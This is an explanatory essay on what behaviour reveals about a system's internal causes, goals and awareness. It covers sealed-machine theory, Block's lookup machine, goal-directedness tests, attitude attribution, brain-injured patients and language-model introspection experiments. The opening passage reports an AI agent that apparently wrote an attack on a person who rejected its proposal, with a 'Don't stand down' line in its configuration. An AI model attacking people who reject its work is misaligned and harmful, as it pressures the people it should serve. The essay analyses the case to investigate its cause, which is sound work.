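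Even if the claim is true, it rules out only a direct order. The operator said that the agent's configuration contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and that he could not tell which model had introduced or changed some of the lines. An instruction not to stand down could easily make an agent more likely to attack someone who rejects its work, whether a person or the agent wrote it.

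An investigator with the agent's files could test this by restarting the agent at the moment Shambaugh rejected the proposal, with and without the line "Don't stand down", and counting how often it wrote an attack without orders. If attacks were common only with the line in place, the configuration would explain much of what happened. If the agent never wrote one in either case, the operator's denial would look less credible. But the investigator would need the files exactly as they were that day, and would have to know which of the several models was running at the time.

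## Can systems that behave alike differ in what causes their actions?

Two systems can respond identically to every input even though their actions have different internal causes. An investigator with an agent's files can change them and run the agent again, but someone without that access can only send inputs and observe the responses, which can't distinguish two such systems. Results from computer science and philosophy show how serious this problem is and what extra knowledge reduces it.

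### Experiments on a sealed machine

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine from its inputs and outputs. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. The box that presses its lever on every second flash is such a machine, and it needs only two states, one for an odd number of flashes so far and one for an even number.

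Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. Suppose an observer sends a box 1,000 flashes and it responds to every second one. Another box with a much longer counter could do the same and then never respond again. A further 1,000 flashes would rule out that second box, but not one that stops after 2,000.

In *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012), Fields explains that a finite experiment can establish a minimum number of internal states but never a maximum. If a box that follows fixed rules responds to a flash with a press on one occasion but not on another, it must have at least two states, but it might have a million. Fields adds that no finite record can prove that all the observations came from the same system, since someone might have swapped the box overnight. Scientists can still propose that the box has two states and test the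 idea, but they cannot show that their description of the box is complete.

Moore's conclusion changes if the observer knows a limit on the number of states, perhaps from a parts list. If two boxes have at most n states each, and both begin from a fixed starting state, any difference in their behaviour will show up in some series of at most 2n − 1 inputs. An observer who can reset the box could try every series of that length. Two states would require eight series of three minutes, each minute lit or dark. Ten states would require 524,288 series of 19 minutes, which would take about 19 years.

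A better choice of inputs can save much of that time, but some boxes are slow to identify by any method. A ten-state box could work like a combination lock, pressing only after one particular series of ten lit and dark minutes and starting again after any mistake. There are 1,024 possible series, and a similar box with 20 states has more than a million. If the observer cannot reset the box, one test may also make another impossible. For example, if the first flash blows a fuse, nobody can find out what that box would have done if its first minute had been dark.

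### Two boxes that no flash can tell apart

Even a complete set of tests identifies only the behaviour of a machine, because machines with different insides can behave identically forever. Consider two ways to build the box that presses on every second flash:

- Box A has one switch. Each flash flips it, and the box presses if the switch was on when the flash came.
- Box B has two switches. If they are in the same position when a flash comes, the first one flips. If they are in different positions, the second one flips and the box presses.

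| Flash | Box A's switch before the flash | Box B's switches before the flash | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off, off | No |
| 2 | On | On, off | Yes |
| 3 | Off | On, on | No |
| 4 | On | Off, on | Yes |
| 5 | Off | Off, off | No |

Both boxes return to their starting states after four flashes, so they will match for any number of flashes. But their presses have different causes. Box A is in the same state before the second and fourth flashes. In Box B, the first switch is on before the second flash and the other is on before the fourth, so two presses that look the same come from different internal states.

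An observer who opened the boxes could tell them apart at once. Damage might also reveal the difference. If Box A's switch jams in the off position, the box never presses again, whereas if Box B's second switch does, the box soon starts to press on every flash.

Without opening either box, an observer can learn some facts about the inside that are true of both. Both must store whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even. If the observer has recorded every input, they can infer from the behaviour that the presses depend on an internal state, but not which parts hold that state.

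### A machine made of memorised answers

The philosopher Ned Block gave a much larger example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After each new remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far.

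Block argued that this machine could respond as sensibly as a person and still have "the intelligence of a toaster", so the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence. A programmer thought of every reply before the conversation started. If the machine answers a question with a clever pun, the question triggered the pun, but the programmer's earlier work explains why that question led to it.

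Tests for a hidden controller would fail to detect these programmers. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives intelligent replies that come from someone else. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question, so an observer could expose them by controlling what they hear. Block's programmers never hear the question, and could all be dead by the time someone asks it.

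The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block notes that a branching tree would take less space, because conversations with the same beginning could share a branch. If the programmers also stored only one reply to each remark, the tree would branch only at the questioner's 50 sentences, but it would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

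Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could manage. He estimated that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, based on 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store that holds N bits can cover a conversation of roughly this length:

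seconds = log₂(N) / 16.7

Shieber first imagined a store the size of the universe that holds one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any particle. It could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if the answer also has to travel from the store to the speaker in time. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds.

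Block had already replied to this kind of objection. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if nobody could build it. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would leave room for any amount of storage.

The first reply is reasonable for Block's purpose, but an observer of a real system only has to consider systems that could exist. If Shieber's assumptions are roughly right, an hour of sensible replies to unpredictable questions shows that the system is not just reading from a complete list. Behaviour and physics together can therefore rule out some internal causes, but not a shorter list supplemented with tricks, which Block thought might imitate ordinary people quite well. The size argument also does not rule out another of his examples, a computer that calculates the movements of every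 particle in a person's body. That computer could continue for years without more storage because it would keep solving the same equations.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's reasoning in a different way. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. One possible weakness is that a list cannot include news from after its completion. Block answered that the programmers could imitate someone who had been cut off from the world for years, and that such a person would still be intelligent.

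### Loops without a trace in behaviour

The unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, involves pairs of systems that need much less storage. One system has internal loops, so a part can affect its own later state. The other has no loops but gives the same outputs for as long as the experiment lasts.

Box A, for example, contains a loop because each new position of its switch depends on the last one. An engineer could replace that switch with a chain of 60, one for each minute of an hour-long experiment. The first switch records whether a flash came in the first minute. Each later switch combines the previous switch's position with its own minute's input to record whether the number of flashes so far is odd. The signal only moves down the chain, so there is no loop, but the arm presses in the same minutes as before.

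A list of responses to every series of lit and dark minutes in that hour would need 2⁶⁰ entries, or about a billion billion. The chain needs only 60 switches because each minute adds one switch to the chain but doubles the length of the list. If unfolding a brain took one copy of it for each millisecond, an hour of behaviour would require 3.6 million copies. That many would fit on Earth, though no one is likely to build them.

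Doerig and colleagues used the argument against theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, particularly integrated information theory, which implies that a network without loops is not conscious, whatever it does. But the looped and unfolded networks would give the same answers to any question about their experience. Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or impossible to test.

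One reply is that researchers can examine a system's internal structure as well as ask it questions. Doerig and colleagues anticipated this reply and argued that internal structure cannot count as evidence of consciousness when the dispute is about which structures produce it. Some defenders of the theory respond that consciousness research starts from people's own experience, not from behaviour alone, and then extends the findings to other systems.

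The argument is less of a threat to claims about what causes an action than to theories of consciousness. An engineer can open the box to see whether it contains a loop, then interrupt the loop to find out whether the presses depend on it, without assuming a disputed theory of consciousness. Both boxes store whether the number of flashes was odd, but the unfolded box passes this information to a new switch each minute. An outside observer can therefore tell that the system has a memory, but not whether the memory is in a loop.

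The two boxes also stop behaving alike when the chain runs out. In the 61st minute the unfolded box has no switch left, while Box A carries on. An observer who knew the chain's maximum length could tell the boxes apart by testing them for longer than that. Without a known limit, Moore's problem returns, because any test might have ended before the chain did.

### Does autonomy make behaviour undecidable?

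According to a different argument, outside observers cannot fully predict an autonomous system, even if they know how it works. Azadi (2025) says in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that some questions about any such system's future behaviour are undecidable. A type of question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every case of it correctly in a finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

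Azadi calls a system autonomous if it meets three conditions. Its internal states do not depend solely on its current input, its actions depend partly on those states, and it can read from and write to its environment. He argues that such a system can run any program if it can achieve arbitrary goals. Its internal states represent the states of a universal computer, and the environment serves as the computer's memory tape. Determining whether the system will ever reach a certain state is then a form of the halting problem.

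The three conditions are not enough to reach that conclusion. A thermostat with separate on and off temperatures seems to meet all of them, because it acts on a memory and both measures and changes the room's temperature. But it cannot run arbitrary programs, and its behaviour is easy to predict. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the system can achieve arbitrary goals, because one of the goals it uses is to run any program. Azadi includes this assumption in his first theorem but leaves it out of the statement of his second, which claims that autonomy implies undecidability.

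The proof also depends on an unlimited tape. Suppose a box with 20 switches sits in a sealed room whose relevant features amount to another 20 switches, and fixed rules govern both. Together they have about 1.1 trillion possible configurations, so they must repeat one within that many steps and then cycle. A computer that simulated a million steps a second could find out in less than two weeks whether the box would ever press. With 100 more switches, the calculation would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the question would still be decidable. Azadi treats finite machines as decidable and lists the assumption of unbounded resources as a limitation.

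Even where undecidability applies, an observer can collect evidence about causes. The undecidable question is whether something will *ever* happen, and a procedure has to answer it correctly for every possible starting point. An observer who randomises the lamp asks a much easier question, such as how much more often the box presses within a minute of a flash, and can answer it by counting presses.

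Undecidability is also a poor sign of autonomy. If a person with an unlimited supply of paper worked through an arbitrary program and moved a puppet's arm when the program stopped, nobody could predict for every program whether the arm would move, yet the puppet would have no control over it. Azadi says that artificial intelligence systems cannot have genuine autonomy, although a program with memory and access to files appears to satisfy his three conditions.

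### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone how its environment responds to actions. They call this information a world model.

As a simplified example, suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door, and the observer doesn't know how often. The observer asks the robot to press the button 100 times, but first to declare whether the door will open more than 20 times. The robot succeeds if its declaration is correct. The observer repeats the question with 21, 22 and so on. If the robot chooses "more" up to 39 and switches at 40, the observer can infer, without watching the door, that it probably opens on about 40% of presses.

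Richens and colleagues' theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two possible actions.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For goals with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

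If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the observer's estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 steps, the observer can estimate a probability of 0.3 to within about 0.07. For a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the error for the same agent could be about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

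The agent also has to be able to achieve goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at achieving the immediate result of its next action, its choices do not narrow down the probabilities at all.

The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training data, the agents could handle longer goals, and the recovered model became more accurate. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot fully see their environment. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

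These results do not contradict Moore, because the observer here knows that the agent is competent, knows which states and actions are possible, and can give the agent any goal. Moore's experimenter knew nothing about the machine.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The method uses only the choices, so an imaginary machine that looked up the right action for every history and goal would yield the same world model as an agent that worked out each action. As with the two boxes, the observer learns what any system with that behaviour must contain in some form, but not how it produces a particular action.

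The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent "believes" about it. Richens and colleagues show that the same method could recover the agent's own model if its choices were consistent with one. But that assumes the agent has a model, which is part of what an observer might want to find out.

### Opening the agent

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied simulated agents whose wiring they knew completely. Each agent lived at the bottom of a small grid and moved left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Its "brain" had up to eight units that could be on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units in between. A sensor came on when a block was directly above it.

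The agents evolved under three conditions. In the baseline condition, they had two sensors and had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3. In the one-sensor condition, they did the same task with only the left sensor. In the hard condition, they had both sensors but had to catch widths 1 and 4 and avoid widths 2 and 3. An agent with one sensor has to remember more, because it needs several readings to work out a block's width. Juel and colleagues therefore expected internal causes to matter more in the one-sensor and hard conditions than in the baseline condition.

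They ran 50 separate populations in each condition for 30,000 generations. For each move, they first looked for direct causes, the states of sensors and hidden units one step earlier that accounted for the state of the motors. Their method compares what happened with what the network would have done from its other possible states, and measures the strength of each cause in bits. They then traced the causes of those causes back for up to 15 steps or until only sensors remained.

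The two analyses gave different pictures of the agents:

| Compared with the baseline agents | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units' share of direct causes | Higher | Similar |
| Number of units in the direct causes | Lower | Higher |
| Hidden units' share when traced back | Higher | No clear difference |
| Length and complexity of the causal chain | Higher | Higher |

Tracing the causes back more than one step shows that earlier events stayed active for longer inside agents in the hard condition than inside the baseline agents. An observer who looked back only one step might miss this and conclude that the hard-condition agents were no more internally driven. Their sensors also contributed more, however, so the hidden units' share did not clearly rise. Agents with one sensor relied more on hidden units in both analyses, but the main comparison included only the 11 of 50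 one-sensor populations that reached a success rate of 80%.

Inspection also showed that the same action by one agent had different causes on different occasions, which an outside observer could easily miss. The agent moved right at two different times in the same trial, and its left sensor was off just before both moves. According to the analysis, the sensor being off was among the causes of the later move but not the earlier one, because the rest of the network was in a different state.

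However, complete access did not settle what counts as a cause. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that no single account of causation is widely accepted and that other methods exist. Philosophers also disagree about whether the cause of a cause also causes the final effect. If a falling rock makes a walker duck, and ducking saves her life, few people would say that the rock saved her life. Juel and colleagues' longer causal chains may include such links.

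Their division between internal and external causes also depends on a convention. When a sensor and a hidden unit jointly caused a motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.4 bits, they split that strength equally because there was one of each. Lewontin's objection applies here because, if neither unit would have had this effect alone, counting units doesn't show how much each contributed. The hidden units' share is still useful for comparing agents analysed in the same way, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the action came from inside.

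The level of description matters too. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar block-catching agent built from 72 simple logic gates. The gates form groups that act like the units of a seven-unit network. The agent behaves exactly as it would if its brain consisted of just those seven units, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour which version it was.

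Albantakis and colleagues then analysed the causes of the agent's moves at both levels. Among the individual gates, they found causes for parts of a move, but they found a cause for the whole move only when they treated the groups of gates as seven units. They prefer the seven-unit description because it has more integrated information, a measure of how far a system's effects on itself exceed those of its separate parts. Someone who rejects that measure could disagree about what caused the agent to move, even with the same wiring diagram and the same record of every gate.

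## What does behaviour show about goals, attitudes and awareness?

People often explain behaviour by an internal state. They say that a mouse turned right because it wanted cheese, that a student praised a politician because she agreed with him, or that a patient lay still because he was unaware of the doctor's request. Behaviour may be good evidence of a goal, an attitude or awareness, even though it cannot single out the mechanism that produced it. Observers tend to make a different mistake about each. They see goals in systems that only react, read opinions into words that someone else dictated, and mistake an inability to move for a lack of awareness.

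### Treating a system as if it had goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to leave her knight alone because the computer would lose a rook by capturing it.

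Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. One objection is that the stance seems to work on anything. A lectern, for example, stays put, just as a rational agent would if it wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world and believed it was already there. Dennett answers that this explanation predicts nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

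Another objection, from Robert Nozick, is that Martians with perfect physics could predict every human movement from the motion of particles, so they would have no use for the intentional stance. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

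*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* uses a similar idea to separate animals from thermostats. One mechanical explanation covers every occasion on which a thermostat closes its switch, so saying that the thermostat wants the room to be warmer adds little. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli. Saying that it wants food covers all of these cases, whereas probably no single physiological explanation covers all of them and no others.

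### An agent or a device?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. The observer gives the two hypotheses equal probability at the start and updates them with Bayes' rule:

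P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on several paths:

| Path | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 100 million to one |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device, by a similarly huge margin |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 900 to one |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, by about 100,000 to one |
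| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 92% |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one. It led to a balloon that was hard to reach, so a simple reaction to nearby walls would have been unlikely to end there.

Whether the triangle is classed as an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to a different one. When agents could change goals, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured an agent, but when each agent had to keep one goal throughout, a device fitted the path better. The triangle that turned at walls could not count as an agent that wanted to avoid them, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The random path was classed as a device partly because agent and device were the only options.

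*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic problem that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is then ideal for stopping the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

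### Changing what the mouse's actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, when its actions had different consequences. The rock fails this test. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but it slips and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

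0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, the chance is only 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should try to go right. But a mouse that always goes right, whatever the reason, would do the same. The observer therefore changes the odds and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the new ones. The same calculation shows what a mouse that wants cheese should do in each case:

| Mouse goes where it intends | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance if it tries left | Better choice |
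|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

Changing the ice is especially informative because a mouse that only turned towards the smell of cheese would switch sides when the cheese moved, but would not learn to head away from the cheese when the ice usually carried the mouse backwards.

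The observer can also use this approach to separate a goal from a means to it. Suppose the mouse now has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up. If it stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it probably cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions. Among other things, the observer must be able to alter how each variable depends on the others, and the agent must learn of every change and choose the best option. A real mouse might want the cheese but be slow to understand the ice, so failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it. The result also depends on which variables the observer records. If they include the mouse's position but not whether it gets the cheese, the procedure will identify the position as the goal.

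The procedure also relies on distinguishing changes to a system's policy from changes to its situation on one occasion. A commenter on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which makes the two kinds of change hard to separate.

A thermostat alone does not pass the test, because if an engineer altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most programs that learn from rewards and then stop learning, because the trained program adapts only when considered together with its training process. Like Dretske's structuring causes, this explains a system's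 behaviour by how the system came to be set up.

The verdict therefore depends on the period the observer considers as well as on the boundary. For example, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note that a person can adapt to cold weather by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

### Prediction is not mechanism

If the mouse makes the better choice in all four cases, the observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants cheese. But a machine with a stored answer for each case would make the same choices. A common objection to the intentional stance is that successful prediction does not show what produces the behaviour.

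Dennett accepts this. He considers it beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour has a real pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. A further claim is that a matching pattern inside the brain produces the behaviour, with a separate state for each belief. He thinks some version of this is probably true, because a brain could not store a separate response for every situation and must build its responses from reusable parts, as a language does. But he regards it as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

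This is a reasonable defence of saying that the mouse wants cheese, but it does not help an observer who wants to know what caused a particular turn. That depends on the inner pattern, which Dennett leaves open. The inner pattern also matters for prediction. As *grokking the intentional stance* points out, a model that has to work in unfamiliar situations should match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires further assumptions about how the system works. Kenton and colleagues' test provides some evidence about those causes. If the mouse's choices change after it has learned about the ice, they depend on something it has retained from earlier trials, although the test does not show in what form.

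Some critics doubt that there is an objective fact about a system's goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They also imagine a grid without cheese, where every route is equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also holds that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether tests can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

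These examples seem to support a weaker conclusion. The grid without cheese is a bad place to test for an interest in cheese, but an observer could replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still comes. Each such experiment rules out some descriptions of the goal and leaves others, as do experiments on a sealed machine.

A system can also have a goal and fail to reach it because it has the wrong information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated grids described in text. They trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the errors may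 therefore have come from a faulty map rather than the lack of a goal.

However, a faulty map will sometimes match a wrong move by chance, and overall the model's moves matched the best route on the real grid more often (87%) than on the reconstructed one (82.5%). It is also unclear whether the model used the map. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, but only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

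Behaviour alone revealed a preference that the model's instructions had not mentioned. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who compared its behaviour only with the assigned goal would have missed this preference, since both routes served that goal equally well.

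### Inferring what a writer believes

When people infer someone's opinion from what they say, the main danger is that they know about an outside cause but don't fully account for it. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's true opinion of him on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour). Some students learned that the writer had chosen a side, and others that the writer had been assigned one.

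| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Someone else chose the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The students took some account of the assignment, since it halved the difference between the two essays. But if the writers would have argued whichever side they were given, they did not need to believe the position they took, and the difference in the second row should have been close to zero unless the essays contained other clues.

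An assigned essay can contain other clues, though. Suppose that 20% of students support Castro. When told to defend him, supporters write a convincing essay 90% of the time and opponents 45% of the time. A reader who sees a convincing essay should raise the probability that the writer is a supporter from 20% to 33%. Jones and Harris found that people do look for such clues. When a speaker defended an assigned position half-heartedly, listeners tended to conclude that the speaker opposed it.

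Later experiments made this explanation less likely to account for the whole effect. Melvin Snyder and Jones (1974) had participants write assigned essays before judging other people's. These participants knew from experience that someone could write such an essay without believing it, but they still inferred that the other writers agreed with what they had written. Daniel Gilbert and Jones (1986) had each participant signal to another person which of two prepared answers to read aloud, one liberal and one conservative. Participants who had called for mostly conservative answers judged the reader to be more conservative. The answers gave little evidence of the reader's opinions, because the reader had not written them and the participants themselves had chosen which ones were read.

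Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama (2002) found that Americans inferred that a writer held the opinion in an assigned essay even when the essay showed little sign of conviction, whereas Japanese participants did this much less.

These results suggest that an observer should ask the same person to argue both sides rather than rely on an overall impression, even one formed after noting an outside cause. If the two essays are equally convincing, neither reveals much about the writer's opinion. Readers who took the posts on Moltbook as the agents' own views may have given too little weight to the owners' instructions.

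### Awareness without movement

Doctors have traditionally judged whether a patient is aware by looking for purposeful movement, and *Can she hear me?* says movement has long been the only reliable proxy for awareness. Repeating a command and measuring how often the patient moves without it can show whether a movement was a response, but this method cannot detect awareness in a patient who is unable to move.

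Brain recordings offer another way to look for a response. As *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains, researchers might ask a patient in a scanner to imagine playing tennis and, separately, visiting their home. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track changes in blood oxygen in the patient's brain, then compare these with changes in healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, allows similar tests at the bedside. The first large study found responses in about 10% of patients in a vegetative state.

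*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults with brain injuries from six centres in several countries. Staff examined every patient at the bedside using the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and tested them with fMRI, EEG or both within a week.

| | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
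| No response to commands at the bedside | 60 (25%) | 181 (75%) | 241 |
| Response to commands at the bedside | 43 (38%) | 69 (62%) | 112 |

The 60 patients in the top row have a condition called cognitive motor dissociation. Slightly more than half of them had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues' figures imply that about one in five patients who appeared to be in a coma or vegetative state followed commands on fMRI or EEG. This is lower than the "up to 1 in 4" that *Can she hear me?* gives for patients diagnosed as vegetative.

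Doctors relying on the recordings alone would have missed 62% of the patients who were visibly following commands (bottom row). Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons. Keeping up a mental task for minutes may take more memory and attention than moving a hand once. Patients' alertness rises and falls, and the researchers had set strict criteria to avoid false positives. Even among healthy volunteers, the share who showed a response ranged from 70% to 100% across earlier studies of these methods.

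A missing signal should therefore change an observer's mind only a little. Suppose that a patient has a 50% chance of being able to follow commands, and that the test detects 38% of those who can and never gives a false positive. After a negative result, the chance is still 38%:

(0.5 × 0.62) / (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5) = 0.38

The detection rate among unresponsive patients who can follow commands is unknown, because they may find the tasks easier or harder than patients who can move do. If it were also 38%, the 60 positive results would imply that about 156 of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands.

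The positive results are not certain either. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was only 0.02 to 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bodien and colleagues point to changes in alertness and the possibility that the two methods measure different things, but false positives could also lower the agreement. The share of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different methods and recruited different patients, so the overall figure of 25% is a poor estimate of how common the condition is elsewhere. For an individual patient, a positive result is still much more informative than a negative one, because a sustained brain response that matches an instruction would be hard to produce without understanding it.

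### Why a language model's words are weak evidence

Language models have the opposite problem, since they can readily describe feelings and thoughts. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argued in 2023 that such descriptions are poor evidence of awareness because of what they call the gaming problem. A model learns from human writing, which includes many descriptions of pain, pleasure and self-reflection. It can therefore reproduce the signs people use to recognise awareness, whether or not it is aware, and without intending to deceive.

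When a person says that their tooth hurts, the words are good evidence because people say this much more often when it is true. If a model would be equally likely to produce the same sentence with or without an inner experience, the sentence is not evidence for either possibility. A model can learn how to describe pain from human writing, but an injured crab that guards its wound has not learned to do so from accounts of animals in pain.

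A model's denial that it has feelings is no better as evidence than a claim to have them, because developers can train a model to deny them. Andrews and Birch conclude that researchers should look for signs of awareness in how a system processes information, rather than in behaviour that training has shaped.

### Checking a model's reports against known changes

Researchers can alter a model's internal activity and test whether its reports change to match. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with concept injection. Lindsey found the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, then told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activity. He added the pattern on some trials but not others, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

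The model reads the same words on both kinds of trial, so imitation of human writing cannot by itself explain why it would report a thought more often after an injection. The timing of the report also matters, because an injected concept can affect what the model writes, and the model might then infer the injection from its own words, as an outside observer could. Lindsey therefore looked for reports that came before the concept had affected the text. About 20% of the time under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, said at once that it noticed an injected thought and then named it correctly.

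As with brain recordings, a low detection rate makes positive reports much more informative than negative ones. Suppose a researcher injects a concept on half of the trials, and the model reports an injection on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. A report of an injection is then correct 95% of the time. But when the model reports nothing, there is still a 45% chance that an injection took place.

The rate also depends on what researchers count as a success. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) requires the model to say that it noticed an injected thought before or while naming the concept. A response that mentions the right word but calls it one of the model's usual thoughts does not count. In one version of the test in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the model learns that half of the trials contain an injection and has to answer 2 if the current trial contains one or 1 if it does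 not. A model that always answered 2 would be right on every trial with an injection even if it could not detect any, just as a patient who moves constantly would seem to respond to every command.

A model may also notice a change without knowing what it was. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models could detect that a concept had been injected but could not reliably identify it. In one comparison, the model read a record of the conversation and judged whether there had been an injection. This helps show how much a model could guess from the text alone.

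Other experiments suggest that models can hold information about an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, although its internal activity contained signs of the injection. When researchers gave it accurate information about how a model might detect such changes, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to about 40%, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point.

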